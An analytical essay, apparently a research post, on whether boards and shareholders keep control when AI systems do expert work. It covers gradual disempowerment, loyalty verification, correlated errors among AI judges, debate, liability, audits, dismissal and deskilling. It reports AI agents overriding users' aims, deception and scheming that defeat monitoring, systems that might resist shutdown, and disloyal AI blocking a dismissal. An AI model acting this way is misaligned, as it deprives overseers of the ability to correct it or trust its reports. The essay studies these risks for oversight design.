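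Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied to Davidson's notes that people who keep formal power may lose real power. He gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects British taxes in the king's name. Centuries ago, kings had a large say in what was collected and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say. Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI systems would be loyal to. If they served the state as an institution, its human leaders might come to approve whatever the AI systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to resist this.

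Davidson answered that leaders would see this coming and change the AI systems' goals. Another participant objected that English kings had noticed they were losing power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. If this history is right, it suggests that people with formal power usually notice a threat to it and fight. But Charles I had a human rival with an army, and he did not need his opponents' help to understand what they were doing.

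An agent that is loyal to the wrong person can look much like a disloyal one. A comment on the Overcoming Bias post summarises a 2023 experiment in which Phelps and Ranson gave a simple online shopping task to agents built on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both kinds of agent overrode the aims of the person they were shopping for, and GPT-4, the more capable model, kept more rigidly to the alignment from its training. An owner who buys AI experts could similarly find that they put the developer's instructions before hers.

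Davidson's argument also depends on leaders having truthful AI and listening to it. He considers the opposite case, in which customers may prefer assistants that flatter them and governments may prefer assistants that justify their policies. Developers who give them what they want may come to believe their own advertising, and then nobody gets a warning. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts it is a major danger. AI systems have to be truthful where people can check them, which may make them truthful elsewhere, and developers could keep truthful versions for their own use. Another reply to Davidson points out that political leaders already appoint bad advisers when better ones are available.

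Competition might also push leaders to carry on despite the warning. In a thought experiment from the same debate, two companies compete for a week and only the more powerful one survives. People at the first company tell their AI systems to make it as powerful as possible. People at the second ask for the same but insist on staying in charge. The first company wins, but its people have lost control. The reply is that loyal AI systems at the second company could compete just as hard and still let its owners decide how to use its resources in the long term. Staying in charge is a small disadvantage if the owners only set the aims, but it could be a large one if they want to understand each step before approving it.

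### An AI representative for everyone

Some people think ordinary citizens and shareholders could keep their influence if each had an AI representative loyal only to them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has recommended this, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) includes it among its remedies. A representative could read a company's accounts, explain what a vote would mean and warn its owner when she was about to give away her power. Supporters argue that this would work even if people did not cooperate, because shareholders and directors want to keep their power for selfish reasons. They expect most to ask for advice before handing it over and then vote to keep it.

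AI representatives would be especially useful to small shareholders. Suppose an investigation costing $100,000 would save a company $10 million. Someone who owns a ten-thousandth of the company would gain only $1,000, so she has no reason to pay for the investigation herself. If an AI representative could do the same work for $10, she would pay for it. However, her representative would see only what the company disclosed, while the AI scientists would still have the laboratory data.

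Kulveit thinks personal AI representatives would help somewhat but not solve the problem. Companies and governments would have AI systems too, and they could afford better ones. A person who sues a large corporation today faces a stronger legal team, but the lawyers on both sides are human, and she can sometimes outwit the corporation's lawyers. He expects her to lose if her cheap representative faces a more advanced system with far more computing power. AI systems that work for one company could also share information and act together, while millions of personal representatives would have different goals and struggle to agree. He therefore thinks people also need something like a state committed to empowering them.

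There is little evidence on how large these disadvantages would be. Kulveit's research group began to study how AI systems of different strength bargain, but it cut nearly all of this work for lack of money. A shareholder's representative also might not need to beat the company's AI systems in an argument, only to recognize that one of their claims is false and persuade other shareholders to ask about it.

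Representatives could also share a weakness if they came from the same few developers. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' paid language-model use through programming interfaces. If a shareholder's representative and the company's scientists were versions of one model, they might miss the same problem, and they might both be loyal to the developer.

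### Whether owners can tell if their AI experts are loyal

The dispute over loyalty leaves three possible conclusions about the owners of an institution run by AI experts:

- They lose control only if the AI experts are misaligned.
- They lose control whether or not the AI experts are loyal, but the loss is harmless if they are.
- They lose control because they cannot tell whether the AI experts are loyal.

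Davidson's argument supports the view that only misalignment takes control away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that someone might hold this view because people delegate decisions all the time without losing power, provided they can still change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Loyal AI experts would let their owners change all of these, so if the board decided it wanted the antibiotic after all, it would get it.

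One could argue that the owners have lost control anyway, because they get the antibiotic only if the AI experts are willing to make it. On this view, loyal experts are like the kind master in republican political theory. This is partly a dispute about what to call the owners' situation. Whether the loss is harmless depends on how long the loyalty lasts. A developer could replace a loyal model with a less loyal one in a routine update, leaving the owners unprotected.

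The claim that owners lose control because they cannot tell whether their AI scientists are loyal is harder to assess, but taken literally it seems false. If the AI scientists are loyal, the board gets its antibiotic even if it knows nothing about their motives. Shareholders could not read their human scientists' minds either, and few people would say the shareholders had lost control for that reason alone.

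But if a board hands everything to AI experts without knowing whether they are loyal, and gets what it wants, it has been lucky, and on Chin and colleagues' definition success by luck does not count as control. Not knowing who is loyal is also more serious with AI than with human staff, because disloyal people are usually a minority, while copies of one AI model could all be disloyal together. If each of ten human scientists independently had a 10% chance of being disloyal, the chance that all ten were would be one in ten billion. For ten copies of a model with the same 10% chance, it could be as high as one in ten. Human colleagues influence one another, so the real difference is smaller, but a company with many human scientists can usually expect some honest ones.

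Owners also cannot ask an AI system whether it serves them and rely on the answer. Rauba and colleagues note that an AI system typically produces its explanation of a decision afterwards and may not reveal the reasoning behind it. Nor can anyone easily read the system's aims from its internal parameters.

A principal who doesn't know an agent's values can still have good reason to delegate some decisions to it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, note that people sensibly use financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay. The paper works out when a principal who is unsure of an AI system's knowledge and values should let it decide. To let it make any decision whatsoever, she would need nearly perfect alignment, meaning that if she learned exactly what it believed and wanted, she would agree with its preferences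 between any two options. For a limited kind of decision, delegating can be worthwhile even if the system's values differ a good deal from hers, because it may know much more than she does.

Suppose the board thinks there is a 90% chance that its AI scientists are loyal, and that deciding everything itself is worth 60. Letting them choose one trial is worth 100 if they are loyal and 20 if they are not. The average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, so the board should delegate. Giving them the whole company, including its bank accounts and the power to choose their own successors, is also worth 100 if they are loyal, but −1,000 if they are not. The average is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the board should refuse.

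The board is equally unsure about the scientists' loyalty in both cases. When it lets them choose a single trial, it can tolerate being wrong about them, and it keeps control of everything else. So the owners' uncertainty leads to a loss of control only if they hand over more than they could tolerate losing. A limited job may also grow in scope. Herrmann and colleagues warn that an AI system may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may bring about situations that its principal would never otherwise have faced.

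The board could hand over more if it could test for loyalty. Suppose every loyal AI system passes a test and so do half of the disloyal ones. After a pass, the chance that the scientists are loyal rises to about 95%, and giving them the whole company is worth about 42 on average, less than the 60 from deciding without them. If only one disloyal system in ten passes, giving them the company is worth about 88, and the board should do it. For the handover to be worth more than 60, the test has to screen out about two thirds of disloyal systems, or more than 96% if the loss from disloyalty were 10,000 instead of 1,000.

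The disagreement about loyal AI is therefore largely about verification. Davidson could be right that loyal experts would leave their owners in charge, but a board needs evidence of that loyalty before it can safely act on his argument, and the more it hands over, the better that evidence must be. If disloyal systems pass the test as often as loyal ones, a pass leaves the chance of loyalty at 90%, and repeating the test does not help.

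## Which checks on human experts still work on AI experts

The board of the all-AI drug company can still use most of the checks it used on human scientists. Some work better on AI systems, because an AI toxicologist can be copied and its decision rerun with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human. Others are weaker, because AI advisers tend to make the same mistakes and have no salary or licence to lose.

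| Check | What changes when the expert is an AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judging results | Owners can add hundreds of test cases with known answers | Better for competence, little help with hidden aims |
| Second opinions | They cost almost nothing but often repeat the first adviser's errors | Weaker, unless owners choose advisers that err differently |
| Rival advisers | Owners can set a critic against every proposal | Modest help in experiments |
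| Complaints | Patients and customers still notice harm | About as good, if complaints reach a person |
| Pay and personal penalties | The expert has nothing to lose | Mostly fails |
| Liability and reputation | Both move to the developer and to the company using the system | Works, but indirectly |
| Licensing | One examination covers every copy of a model until the next update | Better for competence |
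| Audit | Auditors can get full logs and rerun decisions, but may rely on AI themselves | Better where auditors have evidence of their own |
| Refusal by staff | The restraint leaves with the staff | Fails, unless someone builds a replacement |

### Results, and tests with known answers

Owners can judge an AI expert as well as a human one by results that come quickly and that anyone can see. Slow results become less useful when experts work faster. If a trial takes six years and AI scientists work ten times as fast as people did, the board will approve ten times as many further decisions before it learns whether the first was sound. Other results remain open to dispute. Economists can argue for decades about whether a tax cut created jobs, and a minister with AI economists would still have to decide whom to believe.

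Results are a poor check on an AI system if they come only from that system, as they do when AI scientists both run a trial and report on it. A dishonest human team could fake a trial too, but nurses, statisticians and data managers would all have to keep quiet. The board could restore some independence by asking hospitals to send patients' records straight to an outside statistician. Complaints also help, since patients with liver damage will notice it whoever designed the drug. But if an AI system answers the complaints line, the board may never hear of them.

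A board can test AI experts on old cases, which gives them a large advantage over human experts. For example, a board may want to distinguish a scientist who picks the better of two drugs 80% of the time from one who does so 60% of the time. A company may finish only five late-stage trials in a decade, and the weaker scientist has a 34% chance of getting at least four of them right. If the board can instead give an AI scientist the early data from a hundred finished trials, the weaker one has less than one chance in ten thousand of getting at least 80 right. The result also applies to every copy of the same model, whereas testing one human scientist reveals little about the next.

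The model may have seen the old trials during training and remember how they ended. A high score on heart drugs also may not carry over to a new kind of treatment. Kolt notes that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, particularly on tasks unlike those in their training data. A test of competence also cannot show that an AI scientist is loyal, because one with aims of its own would have good reason to do well on it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists deception and scheming among the behaviours that can stop a principal from monitoring an AI agent reliably.

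### Second opinions that repeat the same mistake

A second opinion is useful because the second adviser may be right when the first is wrong. Take two advisers who each answer one yes-or-no question in ten wrongly. How often they are both wrong depends on how closely their errors are related:

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

Here p is each adviser's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the advisers always err together. If each adviser is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong 6.4% of the time (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064).

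| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both advisers are wrong | 1% | 6.4% |
| The advisers disagree | 18% | 7.2% |
| They are wrong, given that they agree | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| The second adviser catches the first one's mistake | 90% | 36% |

When advisers' errors are correlated, a board that acts whenever its advisers agree is wrong nearly 7% of the time. That is not much better than the 10% error rate it would have with one adviser, yet the board may feel far more confident.

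Measurements suggest that AI systems from rival companies often aren't the independent advisers they appear to be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But models from the same company overlapped more, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for how often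 each of its 130 models is right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a whole panel of AI advisers is worth. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the number of judges, n, and the average correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes:

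independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if they had been independent.

People also share mistakes, but apparently less often than AIs do. Kohli estimates that human panels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three tasks of this kind, about twice as many as the AI panel. The comparison probably overstates people's advantage, because the right answer was defined as whatever most of 100 people had said, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

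More recent models still seem to have this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, to choose the better of two responses. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. A board that consulted all three would get the equivalent of about 1.4 independent opinions. These experiments did not include drug assessments, and the correlation could be higher or lower in toxicology.

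The same problem affects AI systems that mark other AI systems' work. If the marker would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that AI markers therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves. They also underrate more accurate models, because they cannot recognise right answers they would have missed. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a model from the rival Llama family 67% of the time. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

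Owners of AI experts can at least measure how often those experts make the same mistakes. Goldman showed that the value of a second expert's endorsement depends on how likely that expert is to agree when the first is wrong. A board can rarely find this out about two human consultants, but it can give several AI models a few hundred questions with known answers, count how often both models in each pair get the same question wrong, and choose a pair that rarely does.

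The best second adviser may then be a less capable one. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent votes instead of 1.9, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time instead of 90.0%. But accuracy depends on more than independence, since the three leading models from rival companies reached 93.3% without the weaker ones. On a second set of questions, where the leading models lost most of their advantage, the mixed panel did best.

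A board could also respond to a disagreement by ordering a laboratory test or calling in a human toxicologist, instead of accepting the majority's answer. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was right 91% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 63% of the time when at least one judge dissented. Kohli says it is still an open question whether people and AI systems make different enough mistakes for mixed panels to work well.

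### Two AI systems argue before a layperson

Owners can make AI systems argue with each other instead of counting their opinions. AI safety researchers proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides which answer is right. The researchers hope that a judge can recognise a good objection even if the judge could never have thought of it.

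In an early test, Khan and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge could not see (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, they agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate, according to the summary of the results in *Confirmation bias* (2025). This suggests that a more capable adviser could worsen the judgement of a board that hears from only one AI system.

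Debate would help company directors less than it helped judges in experiments that hid the source text from them. Part of the benefit in those experiments came from debaters finding the right passage for the judge, whereas directors can already read the report but cannot judge it. In later experiments without hidden text, debate helped less or not at all.

More recent studies have tested debate on people who already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Their verdicts correlated with the truth at 0.41 after a debate, compared with 0.20 after hearing a single AI adviser.

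Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people about technologies that few of them knew well. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy made three contributions of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised the share of right answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser that argued for the wrong statement half the time, the share did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

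Debate made the judges more accurate but still far from reliable. They were wrong in more than four cases out of ten, compared with five out of ten for guessing at random between the two statements. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3% correct. Directors have more time than these participants and can ask questions, but they also face harder material.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI system had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss a case after the debate. When all the judges were copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed when the panel included a mix of models.

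*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why results vary so much. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge merely noted that the critic disagreed. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible.

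In the successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. A board could therefore realistically have a critic examine every important proposal.

Objections that the board can check itself would help it most. A director who hears that the toxicology model has the wrong structure can only take the critic's word for it. But if the critic points out that three patients in last month's table are missing from this month's, the director can compare the two tables. For the same reason, the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model gains from her veto when the agent can give her proof that she can verify.

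Debate does little against agenda control. If both AI systems leave out the cheap antibiotic, the judge will hear a thorough argument about only the heart and kidney drugs. Debate also depends on each side trying to win. Lupia and McCubbins's legislators can trust a checker who has a reason to reveal what he knows. A developer can create a similar incentive by training a critic with a reward for each flaw it finds, but two copies of a misaligned model might both protect the same bad proposal.

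### Liability, licences and reputation

Fines and prison deter people because people want to keep their money and freedom. Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default care about either, and are not sensitive to disgrace, so it is unclear how a penalty could deter them. Developers could try to give them such interests, but this could make matters worse. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt cites, points out that an AI system that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. A system that valued its freedom might also resist being shut down.

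The law can instead place responsibility on the companies that make and use AI experts, and Gabison and Xian describe several ways American law could do this. If a court treats an AI agent as a product, anyone harmed by a defect can sue any company in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. If the court treats the agent's work as a service, the injured person normally has to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care. The company using the agent could also be liable for choosing it carelessly or failing to supervise it. It might even be liable for the agent's actions in the way an employer is liable for an employee's.

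Software has features of both products and services, so people can dispute who should pay under these rules. One argument for holding developers liable is that a drug company may be unable to detect or repair defects in its AI scientists. Developers can object that they do not know how customers will use their systems. Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and users divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable for what.

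Liability worked well in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, and making AI developers liable could have a similar effect. A developer has money to lose and can correct a fault in every copy of its AI. But a single fault could also injure the customers of thousands of companies at once, and the claims might exceed what the developer owns. If the developer went bankrupt, a principal could not collect a penalty from it, just as it could not collect one from a scientist with no savings.

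Liability also protects people from injury better than it protects owners from losing control. Patients with damaged livers could sue the drug company and perhaps the AI's developer, but shareholders who wanted an antibiotic and got a profitable heart drug would struggle to convince a court that they had been harmed. Kolt discusses a rule that comes closer to addressing the shareholders' problem. It would presume an AI agent disloyal until the agent explained how its actions serve the user, though a board would need some way to judge the explanation.

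Licensing loses some of its force, because the threat of being struck off would not deter an AI surgeon. But it could become a better test of skill, since examiners could try a model on thousands of simulated patients without endangering anyone, and the result would cover every copy. Examiners would have to repeat the test after each update and avoid marking it with a similar model, which might mark the candidate's mistakes as correct.

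When AI replaces an expert, the reputation at stake is the developer's. Kolt cites an argument that companies producing AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage. Customers may also learn from one another faster about AI systems than about human experts. A dental patient who discovers a needless filling learns about one dentist, but when a hospital finds a fault in an AI system, the finding applies to every other hospital that uses the same model. Someone still has to discover the fault first, which is no easier than before if the service is a credence good, meaning one whose quality customers can't easily judge even after receiving it.

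### Logs, reruns and auditors who use AI

An auditor who investigates a human expert has to rely on files and memories. AI experts can leave much better evidence. Kolt points out that developers can design AI agents to record everything they do, and can read the reasoning that the agents write as they plan. This reasoning may not reflect how an agent reached its decision, so an auditor should check it against what the agent did.

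Auditors can also rerun an AI's decision, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first attempt. If the AI scientists rejected the antibiotic, an auditor could give a fresh copy of the AI the same file with the expected sales doubled. If the copy still rejected the drug, that would suggest that sales were not the real reason. The auditor could then remove one argument at a time until the recommendation changed.

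A company can also test its auditors. Kolt describes an experiment in which researchers built deceptive AI agents to find out whether various safeguards would work on them. A drug company could likewise train a copy of its AI scientist to hide bad results and see whether its auditors notice. It could hardly run the same test with human experts, since it would have to hire a dishonest scientist. If an audit finds a fault, the developer can try to remove it by retraining the model. The auditor then has to test the new version on different cases, because the model may have learned to avoid the fault only in cases like those she already used.

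These advantages depend on access to the model and to information about how it was made. Kolt observes that outsiders know little about how the leading developers design and test their systems. A drug company that rents its AI scientists can record what they do on its own computers, but it may be unable to examine the model or learn what the developer trained it on.

Some audits may soon be compulsory or at least customary. Illinois's SB 315 requires AI audits. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that in September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise would be embarrassed but not taken to court. An outside auditor could discover that a developer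 had ignored signs of deception in its models, which no customer could discover alone. The drug company would still need its own auditor to check whether this month's toxicology report was right.

Such an auditor would probably use AI too, because nobody could read everything that AI scientists write. Kolt considers AI monitors promising but warns that they carry the same risks as the systems they watch and may lead people to trust those systems too much. The problem is worse if the auditor's errors correlate with the scientists'. At a correlation of 0.6, as in the example of the two advisers, the auditor misses 64% of the scientists' mistakes. Arthur Andersen had a financial reason to be lenient with Enron, but an AI auditor could miss the same mistakes as its client without any conflict of interest.

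A second AI auditor would not catch errors that the first missed because of a blind spot they share. At some point an auditor needs evidence that does not come from a similar AI system, such as hospital death records, a repeat of an experiment in another laboratory or the judgement of a human toxicologist.

That toxicologist would not have to read every report. If 5% of a thousand reports had a serious flaw, she would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 60, assuming she could recognise it. A sample that size is enough to discover that the AI scientists' work has become careless. But if only one report were flawed, and the company's future depended on it, her sample would have a 94% chance of missing it. She should therefore also read the reports behind the board's largest decisions, even if that takes her months.

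### Employees who refuse, leak or resign

Human staff can restrain an institution even when no formal check does. A chief executive who wants to hide evidence that a drug damages the liver needs someone to change the data, someone to rewrite the report and someone to answer the regulator's questions. Any of them can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, left in 2005 after discovering that the company had invented test data, then informed American regulators. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million.

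Most of this influence is less dramatic. Employees are also patients, parents and voters, so they tend to want what other people want, and this shapes many small decisions that owners never see. Kulveit and colleagues call this unplanned influence "implicit alignment".

A cover-up is more likely to be exposed when it needs the help of more people. If it needs 20 employees and each independently has a 10% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Real employees influence one another and fear for their jobs, so the true figure may be much lower. But if the chief executive needs only AI systems that follow instructions, the cover-up involves no employees who could expose it.

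Human staff also obstruct principals who are entitled to give them orders. The Prussian officials who ignored Frederick the Great's decrees against serfdom used the same power as an employee who refuses to falsify data. Loyal AI officials would have carried out the decrees. An elected minister whose department delays every reform might reasonably think AI officials would give her more control, and the voters who elected her might agree.

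This reply is right that restraining an institution is different from helping its owners control it. Thakur protected patients by exposing his own company. Without this restraint, shareholders could find their company easier to control. They would miss it most when the chief executive was working against them, because they would have no employees to tell them. The public would also lose protection whenever the owners themselves wanted something harmful.

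Developers could train AI experts to refuse illegal orders and report them to the board or a regulator. An AI scientist has no career or mortgage to worry about, so it might report something that a frightened employee would hide. But the developer would decide what counted as a reason to refuse, and copies of one model would tend to decide alike. A chief executive who needs 20 people to agree has to persuade even the most stubborn of them, while wording that persuades one AI copy may persuade the other 19.

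A company could also keep a few people in jobs that any cover-up would have to involve, such as controlling the original trial data and dealing with regulators. Three such people would give the same 88% chance of exposure as the 20 employees if each had an even chance of speaking up and decided independently. To make exposure that likely, the board would have to protect them from dismissal by the chief executive and make sure they could still understand the data.

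## Whether owners could dismiss AI experts and take decisions back

Most other checks depend on the power to dismiss, because a board that catches its AI scientists hiding bad results gains little if it has to keep using them. An audit is worth paying for because the board can act on what the auditor finds, and a rival adviser has more reason to point out mistakes if she might get the job. The threat of dismissal may not influence an AI scientist, but it can influence the developer, which would lose a customer. Dismissal is also useful when the threat deters nobody, if removing the AI ends the harm.

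To use this power, a board needs four things:

- a reason to act, which someone has to notice
- a replacement that would do better
- enough time and money to survive the change
- people or systems that will carry out the order.

The cost of replacing AI scientists also determines how much bad work a board will tolerate. Suppose replacing them would cost $200 million in delays and lost research. If the board expects them to waste $150 million over the coming years, it does better to keep them. If the company's reliance on them grows until replacing them would cost $1 billion, the board will tolerate almost $1 billion of waste.

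### When every replacement is another AI system

Suppose an outside statistician shows the drug company's board that its AI scientists have been rejecting every drug that would sell badly, including the cheap antibiotic. In some ways the board can replace them more easily than it could replace people. It owes them no notice or severance pay, and a rival developer's system could start the same day. It could also run the old and new systems side by side for six months and compare their proposals, which few human heads of research would tolerate.

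But the new system may have the same fault. Say that 30% of the AI systems on the market tend to reject unprofitable drugs. If the fault occurred independently in each system, a replacement would have a 70% chance of not having it. But if the fault has a correlation of 0.6 between systems, the chance that the replacement also has it is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.72, and the board has only a 28% chance of solving its problem. The board could try more systems, but only a few developers make the most capable models. A board can therefore easily dismiss any one AI system and still be unable to stop depending on AI.

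The cost of changing suppliers depends largely on what the board did beforehand. If ten years of laboratory notes are stored on the developer's computers in a format other systems can't easily read, a new supplier may have to repeat much of the work. A board that kept the notes itself and always gave a tenth of its projects to a second supplier could switch much faster.

A dismissal order also has to reach someone who will carry it out. When a company dismisses a human scientist, another employee cancels her pass and removes her access to the accounts. In the all-AI company, AI systems run the servers and the payroll, so the board would be asking them to shut out other AI systems, some of which may be copies of the same model. Loyal systems would do it at once. If the systems were disloyal, the board would need a way around them, such as a bank or a data centre whose human staff would follow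 a director's instructions.

### Whether people could still do the work

A board that distrusts all the available AI systems has to find people who can do the work, or at least judge it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a similar case, in which a company's managers decided to stop using software that had handled the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. It became clear only then that the staff had lost skills, and their daily work suffered. The accountants could not complete the task without the software, which caused major problems for clients, according to Rinta-Kahila's account of the research as reported in iTnews' *AI and skillsets*.

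*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) explains that reliance on automation makes both workers and organisations complacent. People pay less attention to what the software is doing, stop keeping up their own skills and check the results less carefully. Neither they nor their managers may realise this is happening, even though nobody is hiding it. A company could discover the loss of skill sooner, and more cheaply, by taking the AI experts away from one department for a week.

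Reliance on AI can quickly affect people's unaided work. In an experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people worked through fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then tried three more problems without it. People who had used the assistant solved 71% of these on average, compared with 77% for the others. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but the way it excluded weak participants may have exaggerated the difference.

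Most of the harm was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on a test beforehand. The session took only about 15 minutes and nobody lost money by giving up, so a toxicologist with a career to protect might try harder.

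Managers may also misjudge who could take over from the AI. In the logic puzzles described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's results with AI overstated what they could do alone soon afterwards. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a milder result from a board game, where AI improved people's play while they had it but made no reliable difference once they lost it. Still, those who did best with AI tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31), and people who had used AI felt more successful in the unaided round than people who never had it. A manager who chose her emergency team by how well they worked with AI might therefore choose badly, and the team might not correct her because they might also overrate their unaided ability.

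### What happened to the doctors

People who learned a skill long ago might keep it better than people solving puzzles. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen on some days and was off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. Allowing for chance, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

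The study compares two periods, so something other than AI may have changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see many more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a fall in detection, but they did not know how long the doctors had spent looking. The fall was also largest at the clinics that had done best before, as would happen if part of their earlier success had been luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews these criticisms and describes the study as contested.

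In the Polish data, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using the AI, a lower rate than before the clinics had it. The doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI's help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

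| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after doctors had used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If so, the staff of a board that wants to take work back would recover after some practice. But the trial included only six experienced doctors, three of whom got better and three worse, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

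Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on doctors and AI and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting that harm is. Even a firm finding would not cover the all-AI drug company, where no human does the work, because every doctor in these studies kept doing colonoscopies by hand while the AI marked areas on the screen.

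### People who never learn

Experts who are out of practice can regain their skills, but beginners who were never trained have none to regain. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls this failure to acquire skills "never-skilling". *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice software engineers did a task with or without AI. Those who had AI were worse at understanding code and finding errors in it, and they did not work significantly faster. A company would need people with those skills to check its AI programmers.

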